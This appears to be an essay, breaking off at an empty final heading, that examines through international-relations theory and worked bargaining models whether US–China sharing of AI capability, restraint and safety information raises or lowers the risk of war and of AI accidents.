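# Does sharing information about AI between great powers reduce or increase the risk of conflict?

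## Kinds of shared information and kinds of conflict

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and each government has reason to want to know how advanced the other's work is. Information sharing means deliberately letting another state learn something about one's own AI work. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk of conflict. Some argue that rivals fight largely because they misjudge each other, so better information makes conflict less likely. Others argue that an accurate picture of a rival's progress can frighten a government into racing faster, sabotaging the rival's work or going to war. The disagreement is older than AI, and much of the reasoning on both sides comes from the study of armies and nuclear weapons.

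Suppose a government learns from its rival that the rival's best model is three months behind its own, and believes it. The news could calm the government if its intelligence services had been warning that a secret project was already ahead. It could stop planning for the worst, and it would have no need to rush an unfinished system into service and less reason to sabotage the rival's data centres. But the same news could alarm officials who had assumed a lead of a year, because one long delay for safety testing could now let the rival overtake them. Officials who think that the first state to build a vastly superior AI will dominate all the others would find that risk hard to accept.

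A lot depends on what the government believed beforehand. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) cites a Mozilla estimate of four months, while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warns of a gap of up to nine. An American official who relied on any of these figures would take it as bad news to learn that the gap was three months.

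A single figure also averages over very different abilities. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on tests of cyberattack skill, while top American models averaged 76.2%. A government mainly worried about its power grid would care more about that comparison than about an overall gap in months. For a government deciding whether it can safely slow down, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the important question is how large the gap would be if the leader slowed. It points out that part of China's capability derives from American work, for example through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. If that part is large, a leader that slowed down would slow its follower too, and three months would be a safer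 margin than it looks.

### What states can share, and how it travels

The three-month figure is capability information, meaning information about what a state's AI systems can do or how fast they are improving. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, describes what a state risks by letting such information out. A rival that learns of strong cyber defences can put more money into attack or compete in another area. If it learns that the AI systems running critical infrastructure are fragile, it knows where to strike. It may also act more boldly because the uncertainty that was holding it back is gone. However, the brief also notes that governments have at times disclosed strategic capabilities on purpose, and that this steadied relations.

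Information about restraint concerns what a state is refraining from doing. An example is evidence that it has stopped or limited a training run (the long computation that produces a model). Restraint is harder to demonstrate than capability because the state has to show that something is absent. If a government lets visitors inspect one idle data centre, they still won't know whether others are in use.

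Statements of doctrine and intention describe how a state would use AI, such as when it would let AI select targets or what it would do with a decisive lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" for one such promise, in which the United States would commit not to threaten other states' survival even if powerful AI made that easy. They give two reasons the promise would be hard to believe. Evidence about how a state behaves today may be a poor guide to how it would behave with far more power, and its leaders or their aims may have changed by then. Even an honest statement of intention can therefore fail to reassure. The underlying difficulty is that a state cannot bind its later, stronger self, which international relations scholars call the commitment problem.

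Both sides gain if neither has an AI disaster, but sharing safety findings can also give a rival sensitive information or help it build more capable models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of joint research on how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure, which could require that country to describe the infrastructure to its rival. Guest and Williams add that some safety techniques, such as training a model on human feedback, also make it more useful. If a developer even mentions that it has begun red teaming for some danger (deliberately trying to make the model do the harmful thing), listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its model is now capable of it.

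Incident notices are a narrower kind of shared information. One government tells another that an AI system has malfunctioned or caused harm, so that the other does not mistake an accident for an attack. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such notices.

How information is shared matters as much as its content. A government can be candid through a private channel without informing the whole world, but it can also choose what to leave out, and the recipient may have no way to check. Public release reaches the rival along with everybody else, so it is not sharing in the strict sense, though a government may favour it for the same reasons. It also allows outsiders to check what was released. CAISI could run its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro because the developer had published the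 model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. However, CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released models, so it would not include a stronger model that a laboratory had kept private.

Inspection, in which a rival's own people or instruments examine a site or system, gives the rival the most reason to believe what it learns, but it also reveals the most about the host's secrets. The political scientist Sarah Kreps imagines one intermediate arrangement in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the RAND Corporation and Perry World House. Rivals would follow each other's progress through published evaluations, disclosures about models and the amount of computing power in use, without inspectors.

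Espionage differs from all of these because the owner of the information does not choose what to reveal. A spy may therefore bring back better information than a diplomat. But the owner does not know what the spy's government has learned, and so cannot build an understanding on it. Sharing can produce common knowledge, where each side knows the fact and knows that the other knows it. The decision to share is also weak evidence of the sharer's intentions, while a theft provides no evidence of the victim's. Accidental disclosure falls between sharing and espionage, as when an expert at an unofficial meeting reveals more than their government would have liked.

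### Two meanings of "close"

Calling a rival "close" can refer to parity or to proximity. Parity means that two rivals have nearly equal capability, and proximity means that a state is near a threshold that people believe would bring decisive power. The most commonly discussed thresholds are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that superintelligence might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. It also describes how the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

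The three-month figure measures parity, but it doesn't show whether both states are decades from superintelligence or one of them is a year away. Governments can roughly estimate parity from benchmarks, whereas estimates of proximity rest on forecasts, which differ widely. In the RAND collection of September 2025, Miles Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps assumed 15 to 30 years. The three were also using different definitions. Two governments could agree to the month on how far apart they are and still disagree by decades about how near either is to the point where the gap would matter.

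How much a lead matters also depends on the pace of progress. When progress is slow, a three-month lead is only a nuisance to the follower. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, the same lead could mean a large gap in capability, and Patell and Guest mention that a small early lead might compound into a much larger one.

Near parity close to a threshold raises the stakes, but knowing about it may make war less likely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a state losing a race to superintelligence might attack the leader, because it would see the leader's victory as a threat to its survival. The paper also argues that such a race could avoid a great-power war under certain conditions, one of which is that China believes its chances of winning are good enough that it need not risk an attack. By that reasoning, a follower that learns it is only three months behind has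 less reason to strike than one that learns it is two years behind.

### War and accident

Conflict risk is the chance of war, armed attack or serious sabotage between states. Accident risk is the chance that hurried AI development causes a disaster, whether or not anyone fights. Writers on AI races often conflate the two, which causes much of the confusion about information sharing.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a formal model in which states race to introduce a dangerous new military technology and can gain speed by giving up safety. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply to win when they learn that they are nearly even. The bad outcome in the model is a disaster that affects all states, not a war, so the results do not carry over to the risk of war.

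The same information can lower one risk and raise the other. Suppose it shows that the leader is two years ahead. In the race model, this makes developers less likely to skimp on testing, because the follower has little hope of winning and the leader has little need to hurry. On Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, it makes an attack more likely, because the follower now has a motive to stop the leader by force. If the information instead shows a gap of three months, developers have more reason to skimp on testing and the follower has less reason to attack. Judging whether sharing is a good idea overall therefore requires weighing the two risks against each other, and a model of only one of them can't determine how much weight each should get.

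Peace between states would not remove the risk of accidents. Brundage argues that competition between companies already leads them to cut corners on safety, and that would continue even if Washington and Beijing trusted each other completely. He and Kreps disagree in the same collection partly because they worry about different dangers. Kreps worries about governments misreading each other, so she thinks rapid and visible progress would be safer than a long, murky approach to AGI. Brundage thinks the pace itself is dangerous. They also disagree directly, because he expects the race to bring international crises as well as accidents, but a reader could accept much of what Kreps says about misreading and still share his worry about haste.

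### Realism, constructivism and the security dilemma

Realist theories explain state behaviour by power and insecurity in a world with no authority above states. A government under attack has no police to call, so it must pay attention to what other states could do to it. A realist would read the three-month report mainly for what it shows about relative power and whether the balance is shifting. But realists disagree about transparency. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer hold that no state can be sure of another's intentions, now or later, so assurances mean little and news that a rival is gaining is a reason to act. Defensive realists such as Charles Glaser think that a state can sometimes prove, by making real sacrifices, that it wants only to be safe, and that a rival who learns this can relax.

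The political scientist Robert Jervis did much to develop the idea of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. For example, a government may build a large computing cluster to defend its networks, and a rival that cannot tell it from one meant for attack may build a bigger one. Kreps thinks AI makes this worse because there are no missiles to count, only data, code and private computing clusters, and she concludes that more visibility would help. Rendall and colleagues also observe that AI is hard to count, so two sides might go to war each expecting to win. But Vaynman and Volpe, also in the RAND collection, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical, in which case a rival may see a system clearly and still not know what it is for.

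Constructivist theories hold that shared ideas, identities and norms shape what states want and what they regard as threats. The British government can learn that American laboratories are far ahead of British ones without fearing an invasion, while the same report about Russian laboratories would cause a crisis. An observer's ideas also affect whose capability they think it is. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by Google DeepMind, as an extension of American state power, even though it was a private company's achievement. A realist might consider this response prudent, but a constructivist would ask why nobody in London or Tokyo felt the need to respond in the same way.

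These theories and the race models give four main positions on what sharing does.

| Position | What information changes | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Misperception argument | Mistaken beliefs about a rival's strength or plans | Lower conflict risk, provided that the mistakes were what made fighting look attractive |
| Realist argument from shifting power | Estimates of how soon a rival will pull ahead or gain decisive power | Higher conflict risk when the news is that a rival is rising fast |
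| Race models | Competitors' estimates of how near they are to parity | Lower accident risk if they prove far apart, higher if they prove close; no prediction about war |
| Constructivism | Little by itself, since the relationship gives it meaning; repeated exchange may alter the relationship | Lower conflict risk between states that trust each other, and possibly higher between states that see each other as enemies |

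## The case that shared information prevents wars of misperception

The misperception argument starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Two states that fight over a province usually end up with some division of it, and both would have been better off agreeing to that division without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states so often fail to reach such agreements. He argues that explaining a war requires showing what stopped the two governments from finding a settlement they both preferred, as well as showing that a government expected to gain more from the war than it would lose. One of his two main answers is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has reasons to lie about them. If that is right, information that a rival could believe would prevent some wars.

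### A bargaining example

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize, and each side suffers damage worth 0.1. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights. Only B knows whether it is weak or strong. In an AI dispute, the prize might be the output of a chip factory in a third country, and B's hidden strength might be the AI systems it has built for cyber defence.

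| | Weak B | Strong B |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning a war | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| What A expects from war, after costs | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| What B expects from war, after costs | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Largest share A can take without a war | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A weak B expects only 0.2 from fighting, so it will let A take up to 0.8. A expects 0.6 from fighting a weak B, so any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is better for both than war. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Against a strong B, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.5. In either case, a peaceful deal exists if the two sides can divide the prize and their leaders do not enjoy gambling. Fearon thinks these conditions usually hold, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another.

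But A doesn't know which range applies. It can safely demand 0.5, which either kind of B will accept, or it can demand 0.8, which only a weak B will accept. If A thinks that B is weak with probability 0.6, the risky demand gives A an expected 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. That is more than the safe 0.5, so A makes the risky demand, and war follows 40% of the time. A is acting rationally when it accepts this risk for the sake of a better deal, and with these numbers it will do so whenever it puts the chance of a weak B above 0.4.

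If B could credibly disclose its strength, A would demand 0.8 from a weak B and 0.5 from a strong one, and neither would fight. A's expected payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.68, but B would gain nothing. A strong B gets 0.5 whether it fights or settles, and a weak B gets 0.2 with or without disclosure. This is partly because A makes the only offer in the example. In more even bargaining, B would get some of the benefit of avoiding war. Still, a state may have little reason to share a secret, even when sharing it would prevent a war.

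Incomplete disclosure can also make things worse. If A had initially thought there was only a 0.3 chance that B was weak, it would have made the safe demand and there would have been no war. Suppose A then sees accurate evidence of weakness, such as poor test results for one of B's systems, and raises its estimate to 0.5. The risky demand is now worth 0.55 to A, so A makes it, and by A's own estimate the chance of war rises from zero to 50%. Uncertainty had kept A cautious, and Guest and Williams worry about losing this effect when rivals share capability information. The model supports disclosure that settles whether B is strong, but not every disclosure that makes A a little better informed.

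Uncertainty alone does not produce a war. Erik Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. In the example, A holds the same beliefs and makes the same demand every time, and the result is peace 60% of the time. The misperception argument is therefore hard to test against history, because historians can find uncertainty before almost any war and also before many crises that ended without war.

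### Why states do not simply tell each other

A would learn nothing by asking B how strong it is, because B would claim to be strong whether or not it was. A weak B would lie because it would get 0.5 instead of 0.2 if A believed it. Fearon shows that when B loses nothing by making an announcement, A generally makes the same demand whatever B announces, so the risk of war does not change.

To be believed, a strong B has to do something that a weak B would not want to, such as mobilising troops or making a public promise that would ruin its leaders if they broke it. These signals often work because they make war more likely, so a state that is unwilling to fight will avoid them. Fearon suggests that a rising state may even seek out a conflict to show that it is stronger than others think. A government could likewise launch a damaging cyberattack to prove what its AI systems can do. Both sides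 would be better off if it could prove this peacefully.

Fearon's account of July 1914 shows that a warning alone can achieve little. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that his government would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was true, but the Germans expected to hear it whether or not Russia meant to fight.

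States also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50% if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its army had improved over the previous decade. It repeatedly offered compromises in 1903, which Russia refused. Fearon thinks the Japanese might have shared what they knew if that would have changed Russian minds. But the Russians had no reason to believe them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have reduced its chances.

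The Japanese problem looks worse for AI. Much of a state's strength in cyberattack comes from knowing flaws in its rival's systems, which the rival could repair if the state revealed them. A government that hears a modest account of its rival's AI also has to consider that the rival may be planning a surprise. The misperception argument therefore holds only if governments are willing to talk and can verify what they are told.

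### Whether both sides can be optimistic

The historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the best-known version of the misperception argument, that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If A and B were both certain of victory, each would expect 0.9 from a war, and no division of a prize worth 1 could satisfy them both. Scholars call this mutual optimism. Blainey blamed it largely on national moods and on leaders who avoid unwelcome facts. If he was right, better information might not help much, because leaders who ignore their own generals can also ignore a rival's disclosures.

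Fearon argued that rational leaders could disagree in this way only because of private information. He recognised that analysts with the same facts might still disagree because war is complicated, but he classed this as a limit on rationality. That limit could matter a great deal for AI, because neither Washington nor Beijing has much experience of fighting with or against AI systems. They could look at the same test results and still disagree about what a system would be worth in a war.

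Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism cannot lead rational states to war. They imagine a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide whether to play. The higher number wins, but playing costs a small fee, and the game goes ahead only if both agree. Alice should not play with a 4, even though it seems to give her good odds, because Bob would not agree to play with a 3 or less, so her 4 could at best tie. The same is true for Bob, so neither will play with a 4. A 5 can then at best tie, so neither will play with a 5 either. That leaves only a 6, which can only tie with another 6, and both would lose the fee, so rational players never play. By the same logic, a state should treat its rival's willingness to fight as evidence of the rival's strength, and settle.

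However, the result depends on the rule that war requires both states' agreement. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this rule lets one state impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their model, which is much like the one above, a state that dislikes an offer can reject it and go to war. War then happens exactly when A is confident that B is weak and B knows that it is strong, which they count as mutual optimism. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, maintain that when either side can choose to fight, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other.

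Slantchev and Tarar's assumption seems closer to real life, since a state can attack without its victim's consent. But the dispute matters little for information sharing. Fey and Ramsay make clear in their 2007 paper that they do not consider private information unimportant. In the example above, A stops making the demand that leads to war once it learns that B is strong, whether or not its earlier belief is called optimism.

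### Misjudged intentions

Rivals can misjudge each other's aims as well as their strength. Robert Jervis described two opposite ways this can happen in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, and returned to them in *War and Misperception* (1988). In the spiral model, two states exaggerate each other's hostility. Each arms and makes threats to protect itself, which convinces the other that it was right to be afraid. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, perhaps because they have been trying to conciliate it. Reassurance would help in the first case but could invite an attack in the second. Jervis thinks disputes over the two models are mostly about what a particular state wants, so believable information about its aims would be very valuable.

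He thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own motives are peaceful tend to assume everyone else knows it too. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of China intervening to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. When China did intervene, American leaders concluded that it must be implacably hostile. A government that regards its own AI programme as purely defensive could easily repeat this mistake.

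Jervis gives an example of information that might have corrected such an error. The historian Robert Seton-Watson believed that even the most anti-Russian member of Disraeli's cabinet would have been reassured if he could have read the tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London. But if the Russians had known that the British were reading the telegrams, they could have written some to deceive them. Jervis suggests that Soviet spying on the United States may likewise not have been entirely harmful, because it could have given Moscow convincing evidence that American motives were defensive. Deliberate sharing lacks this advantage because the sender knows who will read the information.

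Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, is more hopeful about inspection. He starts from Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each would rather help catch the stag, but will chase a rabbit if he suspects that another hunter is about to. Inspection helps in situations like this because it calms immediate fears and gives warning of later trouble, although it cannot guarantee that a rival's aims will stay the same. Jervis also recommends splitting a large exchange into small ones, so that neither side can lose much before it discovers that the other has cheated. For example, two governments that wanted to limit AI training could agree to limits one month at a time and check compliance after each month.

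He adds that the security dilemma nearly disappears when observers can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A state that builds only fortresses shows that it isn't planning a conquest. If offensive weapons are also slow to build and hard to disguise, its neighbours can safely wait until they see them before arming. Charles Glaser, a defensive realist, develops this reasoning in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). States that want only security can still drive each other into competition, but how badly depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell the two apart. Glaser therefore thinks cooperation is sometimes sensible even with no authority above states.

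AI does not fit these conditions well. A system that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and developers can release a much better one within months. Knowing what a rival's model can do would therefore reveal little about the rival's motives. Restraint might reveal more, if the rival gave up something an aggressor would want to keep.

Accurate perception would not have prevented every war. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him sooner, and that if Hitler had understood them, he might have found better ways to fight. He also suspects that the misjudged intentions of July 1914, which Fearon stresses, were not crucial, because Germany would probably have gone to war even if it had known it would face Britain, France and Russia together. But he believes the leaders of 1914 might well have held back if they had known the war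 would last four years.

No government could have shared that last fact, because no government knew it. Disclosure only helps when one side knows something that the other does not. Nobody can yet answer some of the most dangerous questions about AI, such as whether the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the rest. Two governments could be completely open with each other and still both be wrong about this.

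Even without misperception, great powers might not trust each other to keep a bargain once one of them had become much stronger. This commitment problem is Fearon's other main explanation for war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of his explanations to superintelligence and describes the commitment problem as the greater danger.

### Institutions as a source of information

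Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explains why governments set up international institutions that have little power to compel them. He argues in part that useful deals fail when one party knows more than the other. The buyer of a used car may refuse a fair price because the seller could be hiding a fault. Institutions with common standards, regular reports and repeated meetings give governments more information about each other. They also discourage lying, because a government known for it will find fewer partners.

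This helps solve the problem of a weak B that poses as strong. Fearon accepts that talk can become informative when states deal with each other often enough, in similar enough situations, to build reputations. But Keohane drew his main evidence from trade, money and oil. If a trading partner cheats a government, that government loses some income and can retaliate next year. Fearon points out that such retaliation cannot sustain cooperation when cheating might permanently eliminate the victim. Governments that expect superintelligence to be decisive may believe they face that risk, and it would be harder for an institution to reassure them about a training run than about tariffs.

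Jervis (1999), in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, describes realists and neoliberals (followers of Keohane) as disagreeing about how much international conflict is unnecessary. Sharing information can prevent only unnecessary conflict. An AI institution that collected incident reports and test results could help reduce false alarms, even if it could do nothing about a rivalry in which each side correctly believed that the other wanted to dominate it.

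### Kreps's case for a faster and more visible race

Sarah Kreps applies the misperception argument to AI in "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments expect transformative AI but do not know how far their rivals have got or what would provoke those rivals. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. Americans feared a missile gap that did not exist, and the two countries went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so this period could last a generation, and shortening it would leave less time for a disastrous mistake.

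Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce misunderstandings. For example, governments could use it to simulate how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics or how a crisis might escalate. If rivals ran similar simulations, their expectations might converge. But a simulation's results depend on the information people enter, and a weak B would enter a strong B's figures. Kreps wants participation to be voluntary and would let states keep their own systems private, so weak states would have plenty of opportunity to do this.

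Her argument assumes a moderate level of transparency, enough for rivals to follow each other's progress without inspectors. Miles Brundage's chapter in the same collection gives some reason to think this is realistic. He expects a fair amount of transparency by default, because outsiders can make informed estimates of a country's computing power. But he notes that these estimates can miss data centres the country runs on foreign soil. Outsiders also can't easily tell what a cluster is doing, and better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Rivals would therefore know more about each other's resources than about each other's capabilities, and in the bargaining example, such incomplete knowledge could make a cautious state bolder.

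Kreps admits that states may not want to be transparent. A state that opens up when the other does not may be at a disadvantage, and she thinks China might see an advantage in secrecy. She answers that transparency could grow gradually, through steps that each side can verify. This is sensible and close to what Jervis recommends, but gradual steps take time, and a faster race would leave less time for them.

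The bigger weakness is that Kreps's reasoning supports transparency better than it supports acceleration. She compares a fast race in which rivals can see each other's progress with a slow one in which they cannot. To show that speed makes the world safer, she would need to compare fast and slow races that were equally visible. A slow race would avoid most of the misreading she fears if rivals could see each other's progress. Speeding up a secret race would leave the misreading in place and give governments less time to notice their mistakes.

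If nothing can be done about the ambiguity, faster AI development could still reduce the total risk of war by shortening the ambiguous period. Suppose, for illustration, that each ambiguous year carries a 3% chance of war. The total risk would be about 46% over 20 years, but about 14% over five. If haste raised the yearly chance to 12%, however, the risk over five years would be about 47%, roughly the same as over 20 years at the slower pace. Whether speed helps therefore depends on how much it raises the yearly risk.

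Brundage expects the race to become much more dangerous, partly because competition tempts developers to cut corners on safety. The strategic situation could also change within weeks or months, and a government that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might strike without waiting for better information. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on deterrence theory, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries. Kreps could reply that a slow race might also go badly, since she fears it would produce a patchwork of secret systems just short of AGI, built without shared standards and likely to fail in unpredictable ways. A slow race at least leaves time to agree on standards, though it doesn't guarantee good order.

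The two authors also disagree about how long the ambiguous period will last. If Brundage's forecast of 2027 is right, accelerating would remove only a year or two of ambiguity, while the dangers of haste would remain. Fearon, who also contributed to the collection, thinks it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilising because they could cause panicked responses. The editors raise the possibility that competitive pressure makes states less willing to be transparent. If so, speeding up the race would undermine the transparency that Kreps's argument depends on.

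## The realist case that accurate information can cause war

Even with perfect transparency about AI, a government could conclude that it will be much weaker than its rival in a few years and decide to fight while it can still win. Rendall and colleagues note that scholars since Thucydides have treated uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. If those scholars are right, accurate information can raise the risk of war when it shows a government that it had underestimated its rival.

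### Why realists plan against capabilities

Offensive realism starts from the premise that no state can be sure of another's intentions. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer concludes from this that a careful government has to plan against what a rival could do. He does not conclude that every state is hostile.

Under this premise, information about capabilities carries more weight than assurances about intentions. Suppose China showed the United States a powerful new model together with a doctrine for using it only in defence. An offensive realist in Washington would take the model seriously and disregard the doctrine. Such officials could leave a balanced exchange more worried than before, because they would believe only the alarming half.

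*Hedging for Better Bets* challenges the premise with a model in which a declining state doesn't know whether a rising one shares its interests. If friendly behaviour earned the rising state complete acceptance, a hostile one would behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. The declining state can make pretending less attractive by maintaining limited containment, short of war. Cooperation is then stronger evidence of good intentions, enough to dissuade the declining state from attacking even when the shift in power is large. American controls on chip exports might work like this. If China kept to an AI safety agreement while the controls stayed in place, Washington would learn more about its intentions than if China did so in return for their removal. In the model, preventive war is rational only when both sides already know that their goals conflict. This makes the model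 less reassuring about the US and China, which know that they disagree about Taiwan.

Realists argue that even when both sides would gain from a deal, a state may refuse it because the other side would gain more. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), Joseph Grieco argues that states fear a partner will use its larger gain against them later. He writes the value of a deal to a state as V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap. Suppose that exchanging safety techniques would be worth 3 to the United States and 5 to China. If k is 0.5, the exchange is worth 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2 to the United States, which accepts. If k is 2, it is worth −1, and the United States turns down an exchange that would benefit it in absolute terms. Grieco expects k to be higher between long-standing adversaries and on military matters, so it should be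 high here. Better information could therefore prevent a deal by showing one side how much more the other stood to gain.

Stephen Van Evera's *Causes of War* (1999) considers what happens when a state expects the balance of power to change sharply. The state may see a window of opportunity (a fading chance to win) or a window of vulnerability (a coming period in which it could not defend itself). Both give it a reason to act early and cut diplomacy short. In 1914, German generals expected Russia to complete a large rearmament programme in 1917, and some wanted war before then. The programme was real, so learning more about it did not reassure them. However, Van Evera also thinks leaders often see windows that don't exist. Accurate information about a rival's AI could correct those errors, but it would not remove a real window.

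### The commitment problem

In the bargaining model described earlier, a rising state could promise its rival concessions that would leave both better off than fighting. Fearon argues that preventive war happens because the rising state can't make that promise binding. Once it has grown stronger, it can demand better terms, and no higher authority can hold it to the old ones. The declining state may go to war because it fears the settlement it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

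In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that to avoid war, a state that is weak now but will soon be strong must promise its stronger rival at least as much, over the coming years, as the rival could secure by fighting now. Once the rising state is stronger, it is tempted to break that promise. If the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the rising state is "certain to want to renege". The rival foresees this and fights while it is still stronger. Powell finds the same mechanism in surprise attacks, where striking first brings an advantage, and in disputes over things that are themselves a source of power.

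Fearon's and Powell's arguments don't depend on Mearsheimer's premise. Each side can know exactly what the other wants, which is a larger share, and still fight. In *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), Powell derived a general condition under which they must fight even with complete information. The condition is roughly that relative power shifts by more in a single period than the two sides save by keeping the peace.

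### A worked example

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period, and a war would settle the division permanently. A would win a war today with probability p = 0.5. If A waits, B grows stronger and would win a later war with probability p′. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each period counts for d = 0.95 times as much as the one before, so the present period makes up 5% of the total value and the future 95%. In an AI rivalry, the later period might begin when B finishes a system that gives it a large military advantage.

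By fighting today, A expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If A keeps the peace, the most B can give it today is the whole prize, but one period of the whole prize is worth only 0.05. Later on, B could get p′ − 0.1 by fighting, so A can keep at most 1 − p′ + 0.1. A therefore attacks if

p − 0.1 > (1 − d) + d(1 − p′ + 0.1),

and with these numbers that means whenever p′ is above about 0.73.

| | Slow-rising B | Fast-rising B |
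|---|---|---|
| B's chance of winning a later war (p′) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| What A expects from war today | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The most A can expect from peace | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| What A does if it knows p′ | Keeps the peace | Attacks |

A fast-rising B would gladly promise A more than 0.34, and A would gladly accept, but neither expects B to keep the promise.

The threshold fits Powell's condition, because if d were close to 1 it would fall to 0.70, a shift of 0.2, which is what the two states together save by not fighting. A slower shift can prevent an attack even if B ends up just as strong. If B's chance of winning rose from 0.5 to 0.80 in four equal steps, one per period, A could take the whole prize in each of the four periods before B reached full strength. Peace would then be worth about 0.43 to A, so A would not attack. On this reasoning, an AI programme that gains its military advantage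 over several years is less likely to provoke a war than one that gains it in months.

Now suppose A doesn't know whether p′ is 0.65 or 0.80 and thinks the two equally likely. Peace is then worth about 0.406 to A on average, slightly more than the 0.4 it expects from war, so A keeps the peace. If A learns the true value, it attacks if p′ is 0.80. Accurate information therefore raises the chance of war from zero to 50%.

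If A instead begins with a 60% belief that p′ is 0.80, peace is worth only 0.392 to it, and it attacks if it learns nothing more. Learning the truth would make it call off the attack 40% of the time, which cuts the chance of war from 100% to 60%. A switches from peace to attack when its belief in a fast-rising B passes about 54%. The same disclosure can therefore only raise the chance of war if A's belief starts below that threshold, and only lower it if A's belief starts above.

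The two states also have different interests in disclosure. When the odds are equal, revealing the truth raises A's expected payoff by about 0.03 and lowers B's by about 0.13. When A starts out suspicious, both gain on average. A slow-rising B would then want to prove that it is slow, because that raises its payoff from 0.40 to about 0.52. But if A knows that slow risers can prove this and have reason to, it will take a refusal as a sign that B is rising fast. A norm of voluntary openness could therefore expose states that stay silent as well as those that take part.

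It is hard to tell where governments stand on AI. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction without concrete evidence of it, which is one reason they doubt that states would fight a preventive war over it. They think war would be more likely if a rival's leading systems were clearly improving at an explosive rate. If most officials are this complacent, proof that a rival is close to superintelligence could lead them to attack. But some officials may already believe that the rival is about to win the race and that the winner will rule the world. Proof that superintelligence was still a decade away would give them a reason to hold back.

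*Peaceful Uncertainty* gives some support to the idea that uncertainty can prevent war. Models of the commitment problem usually assume that states know how power will shift. In the paper's model, states have to estimate the shift from their own and their adversaries' past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars, but fewer than the standard models predict. Sharing information about capabilities would make these estimates more precise, and could remove some of the caution that comes with uncertainty.

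### How near the rival seems to be

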